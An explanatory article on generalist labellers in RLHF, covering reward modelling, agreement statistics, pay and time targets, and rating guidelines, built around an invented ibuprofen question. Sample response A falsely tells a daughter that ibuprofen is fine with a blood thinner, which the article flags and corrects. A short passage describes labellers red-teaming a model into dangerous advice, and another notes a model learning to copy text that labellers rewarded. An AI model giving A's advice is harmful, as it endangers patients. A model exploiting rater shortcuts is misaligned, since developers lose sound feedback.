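# Generalist labellers in RLHF: how they judge tone, affect, register, logical flow and facts, and how reliable the ratings are

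## What is a generalist labeller, and where do the ratings go?

Companies that build AI chatbots hire labellers to read their models' answers and judge or correct them. Employers and researchers also call these workers raters, annotators or AI tutors. A generalist labeller takes tasks on any subject and needs no qualification in it. For example, in one shift the same person might check a condolence note, a news summary, an explanation of compound interest and an itinerary for Lisbon, judging whether each has the right tone, a sensible order and correct facts. A specialist labeller works in one field and is hired for a degree, a profession or a language.

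Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made this distinction explicit in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public set of about 40,000 judged comparisons assembled for the chip maker NVIDIA. Labellers needed a relevant degree for the science part, work experience as software engineers for the programming part, and fluency in the language for the multilingual part. The general part, which makes up 46% of the set, had no such requirement.

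Generalists are often well educated. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) surveyed their labellers at OpenAI, and about 85% of the 21 who replied had at least an undergraduate degree. The labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts, and about two thirds of the posts concerned relationships. Whether someone is a generalist therefore depends on how the project assigns the work, so a chemist assigned to judge break-up advice is working as a generalist.

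### From a choice to a reward

Much of this work feeds reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rated higher. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. That makes it fluent, but it will reproduce whatever the text contained, including falsehoods and abuse. RLHF then adds human judgement. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still describes it as the dominant method for doing this.

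The procedure in use today took shape at OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the InstructGPT models, describes how labellers first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. Comparisons came next. In a comparison, the model generates two or more responses to the same prompt, and a labeller picks the best one.

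Suppose a user asks for a message to a colleague whose father has died. Response A is warm and natural but gives the wrong day for the funeral. Response B has the right day but reads like a memo. The labeller chooses A, and that choice enters the training data. A labeller may also record how strong the preference is, and some projects ask for a sentence of justification, but the basic method only needs to record which response was preferred.

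Labellers are asked for comparisons even though a mark out of ten would carry more information. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried absolute numbers in early experiments, but people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. In their tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful.

No company can afford a human verdict on every response a model generates in training, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the verdicts. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the reward, written r. The link between rewards and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

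P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The probability that a labeller prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their rewards, r_A − r_B. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts this gap into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 50%. The formula can also be inverted to find the gap from a probability. If labellers prefer A 70% of the time, then r_A − r_B = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 90% preference corresponds to a gap of about 2.2.

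The reward model's predictions are poor at the start of training. For each human choice, it receives a penalty equal to −ln of the probability it had given to that choice. If it scores A 0.85 higher than B, the penalty is about 0.36 when the labeller picks A and about 1.20 when the labeller picks B. Over a hundred such comparisons that split 70 to 30 in favour of A, the average penalty is lowest at that gap. A larger gap would increase the total penalty on the 30 choices of B by more than it reduced the total on the 70 choices of A.

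Developers rarely see the 70 to 30 split for a given pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons, so their reward model had to estimate the odds from patterns across tens of thousands of different pairs. Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from each reading by asking a labeller to rank between four and nine responses at once, which gives six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.

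The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so a reward of 3 means nothing without another reward to compare it with. (Both OpenAI teams fixed the zero point by convention, setting the average reward of human-written texts to 0.) The same difference can also result from individual uncertainty or from disagreement between labellers. A 70% preference for A could mean that everyone finds A slightly better and wavers, or that seven people in ten care about warmth and three care about the funeral date.

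In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The developers subtract a penalty from the score:

R = r − β × log(probability of the response under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

The penalty grows as the model in training drifts towards text that the starting model would rarely have written, and β sets how strong the penalty is. It is needed because the reward model learned from a limited range of texts, and its scores become untrustworthy far outside that range. A later section covers how labellers' mistakes carry through this last stage.

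Newer methods change the training process more than the labeller's role in it. Coyne notes that direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model. In mathematics and competitive programming, developers can sometimes replace human ratings with automatic checks of the answer. Wang and colleagues give an engaging story as an example of work that still needs human ratings, since no program can check its pace or plot.

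### Ratings that train and ratings that measure

Developers use some ratings to train reward models and others to measure how good a finished model is. The labeller's task can be identical in both cases. Ziegler and colleagues gave the same instructions for their final evaluation as for their training data.

Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. In the evaluation, labellers also rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions, including whether the response had made something up. A labeller who favours the obliging answer during training and the cautious one during evaluation may therefore be following instructions both times, and pooling the two sets of judgements would wrongly make the labeller look inconsistent.

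In December 2024, after a dispute about which prompts contractors could skip, Google said that its raters' work does "not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate helps it measure how well its systems work. The statement appears in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. These measurements can still shape the next model through human decisions rather than a training algorithm, since engineers who see a weak score will presumably try to raise it.

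When the same pool of labellers supplies the training preferences and evaluates the model, the model should score well even if those preferences are poor. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous". To address this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers who had produced no training data. This group preferred the InstructGPT models to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. That is decent evidence that the models had not merely learned the quirks of the forty or so original labellers. It is weaker evidence that they had not learned quirks such workers share, because both groups came through the same vendors.

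### Agreement and correctness

Reliability is how consistent ratings are across labellers or occasions, and validity is how well they measure the quality they are supposed to measure. Developers can estimate reliability from the ratings alone by giving the same item to several people, but to estimate validity they need something else to compare the ratings with.

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of items on which two labellers agree, but two people who toss coins will also agree half the time. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen devised for two labellers, corrects for this:

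kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers each pass or fail the same 100 responses. Both pass 46, both fail 46, and each passes 4 that the other fails, so observed agreement is 92%. Each labeller passes half of the responses. If they did so at random, they would both pass a response 25% of the time and both fail it 25% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and here it is (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If both labellers passed nearly every response, chance agreement would be higher, and the same 92% would give a much lower kappa.

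Several variants suit other kinds of data. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements on an ordered scale more than small ones, so "A is much better" against "B is much better" lowers the score more than "A is slightly better" against "B is slightly better". Fleiss' kappa handles more than two labellers and does not require the same people to have judged every item. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement, and works with any number of labellers, with missing ratings, and with both categories and numerical scales.

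Correcting for chance makes some early figures easier to compare. When choosing between two summaries, labellers working for Stiennon and colleagues agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time on a much wider range of prompts. Ziegler and colleagues report lower percentages, but for choices among four options, where chance agreement is 25% rather than 50%. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with the labellers 46% of the time on Reddit summaries and 38% on whether a passage was positive and happy. If every option is equally likely, the researchers' 60% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.47, almost the same as the 0.46 for 73% agreement on two options. The 46% and 38% agreement with labellers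 correspond to only 0.28 and 0.17.

The researchers reached only middling agreement with one another in both projects, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the task. The gap between researchers and labellers in 2019 was a separate problem, and it had mostly closed a year later.

The agreement figure also depends on when it is calculated. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for their set, which is very high for such judgements. Three to five labellers rated each comparison. Before publication, the team kept the three ratings that were closest together and dropped any comparison where even those three were more than two points apart. They list this filtering among the reasons for the high figure. Because the 0.89 measures agreement only in the data that remained, it overstates how closely the labellers usually agree.

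Even an honestly obtained kappa of 0.84 does not show that the ratings are valid. In the invented case above, all 46 responses that both labellers passed could contain the same false date, and kappa would be the same.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 human comparisons of summaries, then had three labellers compare each of its summaries with one written by a person. The majority preferred the model's summary for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, even though the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. The instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but had not mentioned copying. The researchers suspected that some labellers checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, since a sentence copied from an article is nearly always true to it. When the researchers checked the model's summaries themselves, they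 found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate. The labellers had consistently rewarded accurate copying, while the researchers had wanted the model to summarise.

In a follow-up study, Stiennon and colleagues, many of them from the same team, trained their labellers much more closely. This time simple copying did badly on Reddit posts, as the researchers thought it should. On news articles, however, the labellers still preferred the first three sentences of the article to the official human-written summary. The researchers checked these cases by hand and generally agreed with the labellers. The official summaries, which everyone had been using as the standard, were not very good. When labellers disagree with a standard, further checking is needed to find out which is wrong.

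Coyne adds that the right test of the ratings depends on why the developers want them. If labellers stand in for the company's own judgement, the company can check them against gold items, which are tasks it has already answered. If they are judging a matter of fact, agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. But if the aim is to learn what a varied public finds offensive or consoling, labellers may disagree because the public does, and removing dissenters to raise kappa damages the data. Generalist pools get all three kinds of question, often about the same paragraph.

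### From forty people to thousands

The early labelling teams were small enough for the researchers to know the people they hired. Stiennon and colleagues recruited labellers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and two labelling firms, paid them by the hour, and thanked them by name in the paper. They talked through disagreements with the labellers in a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls. This was a deliberate change from the year before, when the researchers had sent tasks to the labelling company Scale AI through an automated interface, with written instructions and about a hundred worked examples. They had often discovered bad data only after using it in training. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose a team of about 40 labellers, and kept the chat room and detailed instructions.

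When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, thousands of outsourced workers reviewed its answers, some for as little as $14 an hour, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Their employers included Appen and Accenture.

Another Google contractor, GlobalLogic, already employed "generalist raters" to assess search results. Outlook Business, citing reporting by WIRED, says the firm began working on Google's AI products in 2023, when it added a group of "super raters". Goreja writes in Business Standard that these were people with advanced degrees in particular fields, including writers and teachers. By 2025 the two groups totalled about 1,800 people, according to the workers' own count in the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*. Their survey put average pay at $17.47 an hour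 for generalist raters and $21.85 for super raters. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 labellers in 77 countries and regions, whom two outside vendors recruited and managed. No research team can hold office hours for a group of that size, so written guidelines have to replace most of the conversation that was possible in 2020.

Some employers have since moved towards specialists. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed 500 people who had worked on its chatbot Grok and told staff that it wanted fewer "general AI tutor roles", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. But generalist jobs still exist. In an undated advertisement, the data company Turing seeks "generalist raters" in the United States to evaluate how well Google's Gemini answers personalised prompts. Applicants must be willing to connect their Google apps. A degree would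 help little with this work, because the answers draw on the rater's own data.

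## What work does a generalist labeller do?

The job advertisement *Generalist AI Trainer* (AI Training Jobs, 2026) lists the duties as rating chatbot answers for accuracy, helpfulness and tone, comparing answers and explaining which is better, writing test questions and ideal answers, and checking facts. Workers also describe reading violent or abusive material, and sometimes deliberately prompting a model to produce it, which the advertisement barely hints at.

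The invented exchange below shows what these tasks involve. Later sections return to it.

### The ibuprofen question

A woman asks a chatbot whether her mother can take ibuprofen, the only painkiller in the house. Her mother is 74, takes a blood thinner and has such bad back pain that she cannot sleep. The woman writes that she is frightened of making things worse. The model generates two responses.

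Response A reads: "I'm so sorry, that sounds like a miserable night for you both, and you were right to stop and check. The good news is that ibuprofen is fine with a blood thinner as long as it's only for a day or two. Give her one tablet with some food, and try a warm compress on her back. You're taking good care of her."

Response B reads: "Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). NSAIDs are available without prescription in several strengths. Black stools or vomiting of blood require urgent medical attention. Paracetamol may constitute an alternative, subject to individual suitability. Concomitant use of NSAIDs and anticoagulants increases the risk of serious bleeding, and patients should avoid it unless a physician has advised otherwise."

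A is warm and clear, but it is wrong. Ibuprofen can damage the stomach lining and makes platelets less able to form clots, so adding it to a blood thinner raises the risk of serious bleeding, even over a short period. B gives the correct warning, but only at the end, after a list of symptoms that the woman has no reason yet to connect with ibuprofen. B also doesn't address her fear.

### From prompt to submission

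Suppose a project asks the labeller to choose between the two responses, score them on several criteria and write a short explanation. When the labeller opens the task, a timer starts and the screen shows the woman's message with the responses side by side. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for the contractor Telus, describes a similar layout in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity. He sees results from two versions of the search algorithm side by side and ranks them by how well they meet the user's needs and by the quality of the pages.

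Our labeller reads the message and works out that the woman needs a yes or no she can act on tonight. Reading both responses takes about a minute. They contradict each other on the point that matters most, so the labeller searches for ibuprofen and blood thinners, opens a health service's page and finds a warning against the combination. The search takes another three minutes.

The labeller then marks B as moderately better. On a scale of 1 to 5, A gets 5 for tone and 1 for accuracy, while B gets 2 for tone, 2 for order and 5 for accuracy. The labeller explains, "A tells her ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, which is false and could cause a serious bleed. B is correct but cold, and the warning should come first."

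The developer uses the choice to train the reward model or to compare two versions of a chatbot. The scores also show that B won despite its tone. The explanation shows a reviewer whether the labeller noticed the false claim or merely disliked A's chattiness. Turing asks the people who rate Gemini's personalised answers for written feedback that gives their reasons.

A labeller who trusted A and skipped the search would have submitted an equally complete record, three minutes sooner.

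### Writing, checking and provoking

Some tasks ask the labeller to correct a response. A good rewrite of A would keep the sympathetic opening, then tell the woman not to give her mother the ibuprofen and to ask a pharmacist or an out-of-hours doctor whether paracetamol would be suitable. The developer can train the model to imitate the rewrite, and can also pair it with the original as a comparison in which the reason for the preference is clear.

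Ricardo Levario worked in elementary schools for almost a decade before joining GlobalLogic in May 2023 as one of its first 25 super raters on Google's AI products. According to Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, he often graded and rewrote AI responses, or drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products.

When writing a model answer, the labeller sees only the question and writes the whole response. Developers call training on such answers supervised fine-tuning. AWU-CWA and TechEquity point out that examples are especially useful when the goal is hard to put into rules, as with recognising the emotion in a text. It is easier to write one reply to the frightened daughter that is kind and correct than to define kindness for every such reply.

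Journalists are used to this sort of writing and checking. A Scale AI spokesperson told Nieman Lab in February 2025 that journalists make "great general contributors" because of their writing and comprehension skills. For the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (2026), Gretel Kahn interviewed four journalists who had taken such jobs. Al Jazeera's Arabic summary of the interviews, *يدربون من ينافسهم.. عندما يصبح الصحفيون وقودا لثورة الذكاء الاصطناعي*, describes their work. Bettina Blass, in Germany, taught a specialised model to turn press releases and official alerts into news stories with the most important information first. Bisma Farooq, in India, had the duller work of describing images and identifying languages, and missed the creative side of journalism.

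When checking facts, a labeller gives a verdict on each claim, preferably with a source. In response A, the labeller would mark the claim about ibuprofen as false and leave alone the sympathy, which makes no medical claim. Khaleda Khan, another of the four journalists, checked sources and looked for errors while working on xAI's chatbot Grok. She found breaking news among the hardest subjects, because the model had to be kept from inventing details. Job titles don't reliably show who does this work. Nieman Lab reported that Scale AI was renaming its "fact checker" listings "AI trainer" to make clear that checking facts on its Outlier platform was not content moderation.

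Labellers also write prompts to try to make a model fail, which developers call red-teaming or adversarial probing. On the ibuprofen question, a labeller might claim that a doctor approved the combination last year, or ask only how many tablets to give. If the model then gives dangerous advice, the labeller submits the prompt and the response. The developer gets an example of a weakness and a test to run on the next version.

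Pay rules can distort this task. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a project that gave labellers two hours to make the model fail and paid nothing to anyone who couldn't. This gives labellers good reason to reuse a trick that has worked before, even though the developer would learn more from a new one. The rule also pays nothing for an honest two-hour search that finds no weakness, although that result is useful evidence about the model.

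### Sensitive content

Some labellers sort material that a chatbot should refuse to produce, which helps a model or a filter recognise abuse. Fraizer interviewed Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic subcontractor who works on a project that trains Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content, including child sexual abuse material. The company sent her a waiver acknowledging that the work could harm her mental health. She did not sign it, and GlobalLogic seems not to have pursued it, but her working conditions did not change.

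Red-teaming can involve playing disturbing roles. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) quotes a man who spent days pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile to test safety guardrails for Meta.

The Ghost Workers survey, which AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran between April and July 2025, covered 160 data workers in the United States. Some were content moderators or search raters rather than chatbot labellers. Seventy per cent said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or change project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they did not sign. One Telus worker who could opt out expected that doing so might leave no tasks at all. Only 1% of respondents had a time limit on this kind of work, and 62% said their employer offered no mental health support.

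The organisers recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, and the union was campaigning for better conditions. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may overstate how common these problems are across the industry. The 15 longer interviews are more useful for showing how particular rules work.

### Two tiers of pay

GlobalLogic pays its generalist raters and super raters differently for much the same work. Fraizer reported in May 2025 that generalists started at $16 an hour and super raters at $20 or more. Subcontractors hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. By then layoffs had cut the number of raters to about 1,400. Google told Fraizer that GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, was responsible for the raters' working conditions.

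A worker's degree does not always determine which tasks they get. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had wanted experts in particular areas of biology but, except for one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees.

Newer firms advertise much higher rates. According to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, the recruitment company Mercor offers generalists $50 an hour to review AI search results for errors. Mercor's average pay across all AI training jobs is $105 an hour.

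An hourly rate is a poor guide to income when the hours are uncertain. In October 2026 the news site bianet reported on "Victoria", a communications expert who joined a project for a leading AI lab through a firm of this kind. At first she billed 20 hours a week. The number of workers on the project then tripled, and in her last two weeks she billed three hours in total, after many unpaid hours of refreshing the screen in case a task appeared. Two-thirds of the Ghost Workers respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, while only 30% said they were paid for this time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South who averaged 22.7 hours a week, of which 7.8 were unpaid.

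### Time limits and targets

Many employers set an average estimated time for each type of task. A worker at Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she spent all day checking facts, with five minutes for each task, and felt like "a factory worker for knowledge". Another Digitive worker said the man in charge of Google's rating projects had told staff to get their times down or lose their jobs.

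A former Outlier worker had five-minute tasks that involved reading an essay, grading it and writing feedback. Five minutes would be just enough for the ibuprofen task above, because the labeller can settle the main question with one search, but it would not be enough for a response with a dozen claims.

Some employers stop paying when the estimated time runs out. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a three-hour video for rule violations. If he took ten, he was paid for five. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, a labeller who took twice the estimated time would earn only $7.50 an hour. On some Outlier projects, tasks expired at their maximum time and the worker lost all pay for them. Victoria's project was still withholding pay for overruns in 2026, after the client had sharply reduced the time allowed.

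These rules discourage careful checking, especially of the responses that need it most. More than half of the Ghost Workers respondents with time targets said the targets were often too short to do the task accurately. A third of respondents skipped tasks or passed them on every week for the same reason. Skipping reduces the number of rushed ratings, but it may also leave too few long and difficult texts in the data. Some projects restrict skipping, which a later section discusses.

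Accuracy targets also put pressure on labellers. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expected content moderators to be 97% accurate while forbidding them to ask one another too many questions. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas gave AWU-CWA and TechEquity the same figure and said there was almost no training. The instructions, kept in Google Docs, did not cover the range of responses workers had to rate.

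A target of 97% agreement with a reference answer can be reasonable when a question has a right answer, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner. It makes much less sense for overall preferences, on which even Stiennon and colleagues' researchers often disagreed. Labellers held to that target on preferences would do better to guess what the reviewer wanted than to say what they thought.

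Even conscientious labellers may not know what the reviewer wants. Only 14% of the Ghost Workers respondents found their employer's performance measures completely clear. On Victoria's project, the rubrics (lists of points to check) kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Rubric changes also affect the data. If a project gives warmth more weight halfway through, a labeller may prefer B on Monday and A on Friday without changing their mind about either. A later section covers the meetings some projects hold to settle disagreements.

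### What Google says about the ratings

Google told Engadget that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms.

GlobalLogic workers, however, describe their work as training. Levario wrote instructions for training Google's products, and Sawyer's project trains a filter. A Digitive worker who volunteers for disturbing material explained that "someone has to train the bot".

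Both accounts can be true, because Google was talking about ratings, while Levario also wrote text and Sawyer's project deals with harmful content. A score can serve purely as a measurement, but a rewritten answer is most obviously useful as an example for a model to learn from. Workers' testimony is good evidence of what they did, but weaker evidence of how their work was used. For example, one worker who had labelled satellite images on Amazon's Mechanical Turk did not know what the images were for.

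### Labellers who use AI

Developers pay for human judgement, which they don't get when labellers secretly hand the task to a chatbot. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal report from January 2026, says that Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI. A spokeswoman said that the company had caught some contractors doing this, but that doesn't show how many go undetected.

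The pay rules give labellers a reason to use a chatbot, which can compare responses A and B and draft the explanation in seconds, leaving most of the five minutes free. Chatbot use is also hard to detect from the submission alone. A written explanation may have a recognisable style, but a click on B looks the same whether the labeller or a chatbot made the choice.

Monitoring the labeller's screen can reveal more, but it reduces the labeller's privacy. bianet reports that Mercor faced several class-action lawsuits in April 2026 after a security breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. That month, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included invasive screen monitoring and unpaid waiting time.

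Sometimes the employer encourages raters to use AI. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater working on Google's AI models, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters who did not know something were told to ask Gemini, itself a Google model, rather than do their own research. He said the aim was to finish in five minutes and move on.

Asking a chatbot can be better than guessing. On the ibuprofen question, a good model would probably warn against the combination, and a hurried labeller who asked might avoid choosing A. But related models can share the same mistakes. If the model that wrote a false claim also checks it, the model may well confirm the claim, and the developer will record the result as a human judgement.

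## How do guidelines turn several criteria into one verdict?

The labeller in the ibuprofen example gave response A full marks for tone but still chose B. Another labeller might have decided that A's kindness outweighed its one wrong sentence. Developers write guidelines to settle such conflicts in advance so that labellers don't each settle them differently.

### Three published examples

For the final evaluation of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful output follows the user's intention, in clear language and without rambling. A truthful one contains accurate information and does not mislead. A harmless one causes no physical, psychological or social harm. Tone is not a separate criterion. Harmlessness covers kindness and respect as well as avoiding bad real-world advice, so response A would both gain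 and lose credit under that criterion.

The labellers' screen described only the two ends of the 1-to-7 scale ("worst" and "best"). The researchers originally included a yes-or-no question about whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped it because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content.

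When the criteria conflicted, labellers usually had to prefer the more truthful and harmless output to the more helpful one. They could choose the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes domain such as medicine, law or therapy. If two outputs were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, the one more likely to harm the user ranked lower. The exception doesn't apply to Response A, because its error is serious and the question is medical, so B ranks higher.

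In training, labellers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, and the reward model learned from those choices, although the researchers described truthfulness and harmlessness as what they "really care about". To reverse the order, the researchers would have had to decide when the model should refuse a request, and they worried that it would learn to refuse innocent requests too. They left the problem for later.

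Wang and colleagues gave their labellers much more detailed guidelines. Labellers rated each response from 1 to 5 on correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, verbosity, and overall helpfulness, with a written description for every point on each scale. For correctness, 5 means completely accurate with nothing necessary missing, 4 mostly accurate with a little missing but nothing misleading, 3 a mix of correct and incorrect information, 2 mostly wrong or incomplete, and 1 completely wrong. The scales for complexity and verbosity are descriptive, so a response rated 5 for verbosity is long for the question but may still be good.

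The labeller then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The guidelines list the axes in order of priority for this choice: overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, verbosity and complexity. They tell labellers to weigh mistakes by importance rather than number. In their example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. A response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that names England but gets the date and city right.

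The strength of the preference should match the gap between the two responses' overall helpfulness scores. A gap of up to 1 point means slightly better, 1 to 2 means better, and 2 or more means much better. These ranges overlap at 1 and 2 points. They can also conflict with another rule, under which the labeller should choose "much better" if one response is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. A labeller who valued the flawed response's clarity might have scored the two only a point apart.

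Labellers would not have rated the ibuprofen question, because they had to flag requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice and leave them unrated. This is a sensible precaution when labellers aren't required to have medical training, but it means the data contains few or no examples of how to weigh comfort against a dangerous medical error.

Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template for companies that want to commission ratings, are the shortest. Labellers write a prompt, then rank the model's responses on helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". Helpfulness means following the labeller's instructions and helping to solve the task. Accuracy means giving correct and complete information without misleading the user, and harmlessness means posing no physical, mental or social harm. The template has no numerical scale, but labellers explain any trade-off in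 writing, such as ranking a more accurate but somewhat harmful response first.

The order in Mercor's template doesn't settle the ibuprofen case, because labellers could interpret "helpful" in two ways. Response A gives the daughter a clear answer she can act on, so one labeller might rank it first without considering accuracy. Another would say that a false answer can't help her look after her mother safely. Guidelines that put helpfulness first need to specify whether a wrong response can count as helpful.

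### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose another labeller scores the ibuprofen pair on five criteria. Tone is the attitude a text takes towards its reader and subject. Affect is the emotion it expresses and how it responds to the reader's emotion. Register is how well its vocabulary and formality suit the situation, and flow is whether its sentences come in an order that carries the argument. These scores are invented:

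| Criterion | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 5 | 2 |
| Affect | 5 | 1 |
| Register | 5 | 2 |
| Flow | 4 | 3 |
| Facts | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 13 |

A **weighted sum** multiplies each score by the importance of its criterion and adds the results. With equal weights, the dangerous answer, A, wins 20 to 13. A leads by 11 points on the first four criteria and trails by 4 on facts, so B wins only if facts count more than 2.75 times (11/4) as much as each other criterion. With a weight of 3 for facts, B wins 23 to 22.

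The choice of criteria also affects the weights. Tone, affect and register overlap, and together they make up three fifths of the total. If the project averaged them into a single style score, A would get 5 for style and B about 1.7, and A's lead would shrink to 0.3 points (10 to 9.7), even with the same ratings on every criterion.

The descriptions of the scale points also matter. A's advice to take the tablet with food and try a warm compress is harmless enough, so A might earn a 3 for facts under Wang and colleagues' definitions, which give that score to a mix of correct and incorrect information. B would then need a weight above 5.5 to win. A scale that measures how much of a response is true can badly understate the danger of one false sentence.

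A **strict priority order** compares the responses on the most important criterion and moves to the next only if they tie. If facts come first, B wins by 5 to 1 and the other scores are irrelevant. This protects the daughter here, but the rule can be too rigid. Suppose a corrected A warns against ibuprofen but omits a minor detail and scores 4 for facts. B still wins, by 5 to 4, although A is now safe and much kinder. A weighted sum would favour the corrected A unless facts counted more than 11 times as much as each other criterion.

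Ouyang and colleagues' exception for slightly less truthful outputs deals with this problem outside high-stakes domains. A coarser scale can too. If labellers marked facts only as acceptable or unacceptable, the corrected A and B would tie on facts, and tone would decide between them. Mercor's *Writing great instructions* suggests a related rule for checking labellers' own writing, which is to reject any piece with a major error. Applied to chatbot answers, this rule would remove the original A before anyone compared its tone with B's.

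With an **overall impression**, the labeller weighs all the criteria mentally and reports one verdict. Wang and colleagues' priority order partly works this way, because its top criterion, overall helpfulness, already takes account of all the others. The labeller can consider how criteria affect each other, which a sum leaves out. In response A, for example, the warmth makes the false claim more dangerous because it encourages the daughter to trust the claim.

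A single verdict does not show how the labeller reached it. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A labeller might value accuracy, referral to a doctor and calming the user, but which answer they prefer depends on how they rank the three. The recorded choice does not show that ranking, and it gives little guidance on how to judge a differently worded answer. After analysing two public sets of safety comparisons, Buyl and colleagues concluded that labellers had too much latitude and often used it arbitrarily.

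Labellers' written explanations give a little evidence of how they weigh the criteria. Wang and colleagues searched these explanations for words associated with each axis. About 49% contained a word about correctness, about 50% contained a word about coherence, and 31% mentioned length or detail, which the guidelines say should rarely affect the choice. Labellers may have given length too much weight, but the search counted "detailed" and "thorough" as words about length, and a labeller could use either to praise a complete answer.

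### Whose judgement is it?

The purpose of the ratings affects how to combine and test them. Coyne distinguishes three roles for labellers. In *extension*, labellers answer as the system's designers would if they had time to judge every case, and the designers can overrule them freely. In *evidence*, labellers' judgements give the designers reason to believe something about the world or about what a community thinks. In *authority*, labellers represent the public, and their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree with it.

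All three appear in existing projects. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and chose labellers partly for agreeing with them, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. He classes work at Anthropic by Bai and colleagues (2022) as evidence, because they mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. His example of authority is "jury learning", by Gordon and colleagues (2022), in which the developer decides which groups of labellers determine the verdict and in what proportions.

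For **facts**, the developer should choose people who know the subject or can research it, and ask them whether the claim is true. Taking a majority vote makes sense if they are usually right and make their mistakes independently, which they don't if they all ask the same chatbot. If three independent labellers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if a popular misconception means that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time.

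Tone is mostly a matter for extension. Coyne argues that there is no correct answer to whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people. The company can therefore choose labellers who apply its style guide well, ask them which response fits the guide best, and treat disagreement as error. To judge whether a tone is appropriate in a particular culture, however, it needs evidence from people who know that culture.

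**Affect** also seems to fit the evidence role, with ratings serving as evidence of how people react. To learn whether A's opening would comfort the frightened daughter, a developer could recruit people who have cared for a sick parent and ask how most people in her position would feel. If seven in ten find it comforting and three find it patronising, the developer should keep the 70% figure, because a majority vote would hide the disagreement.

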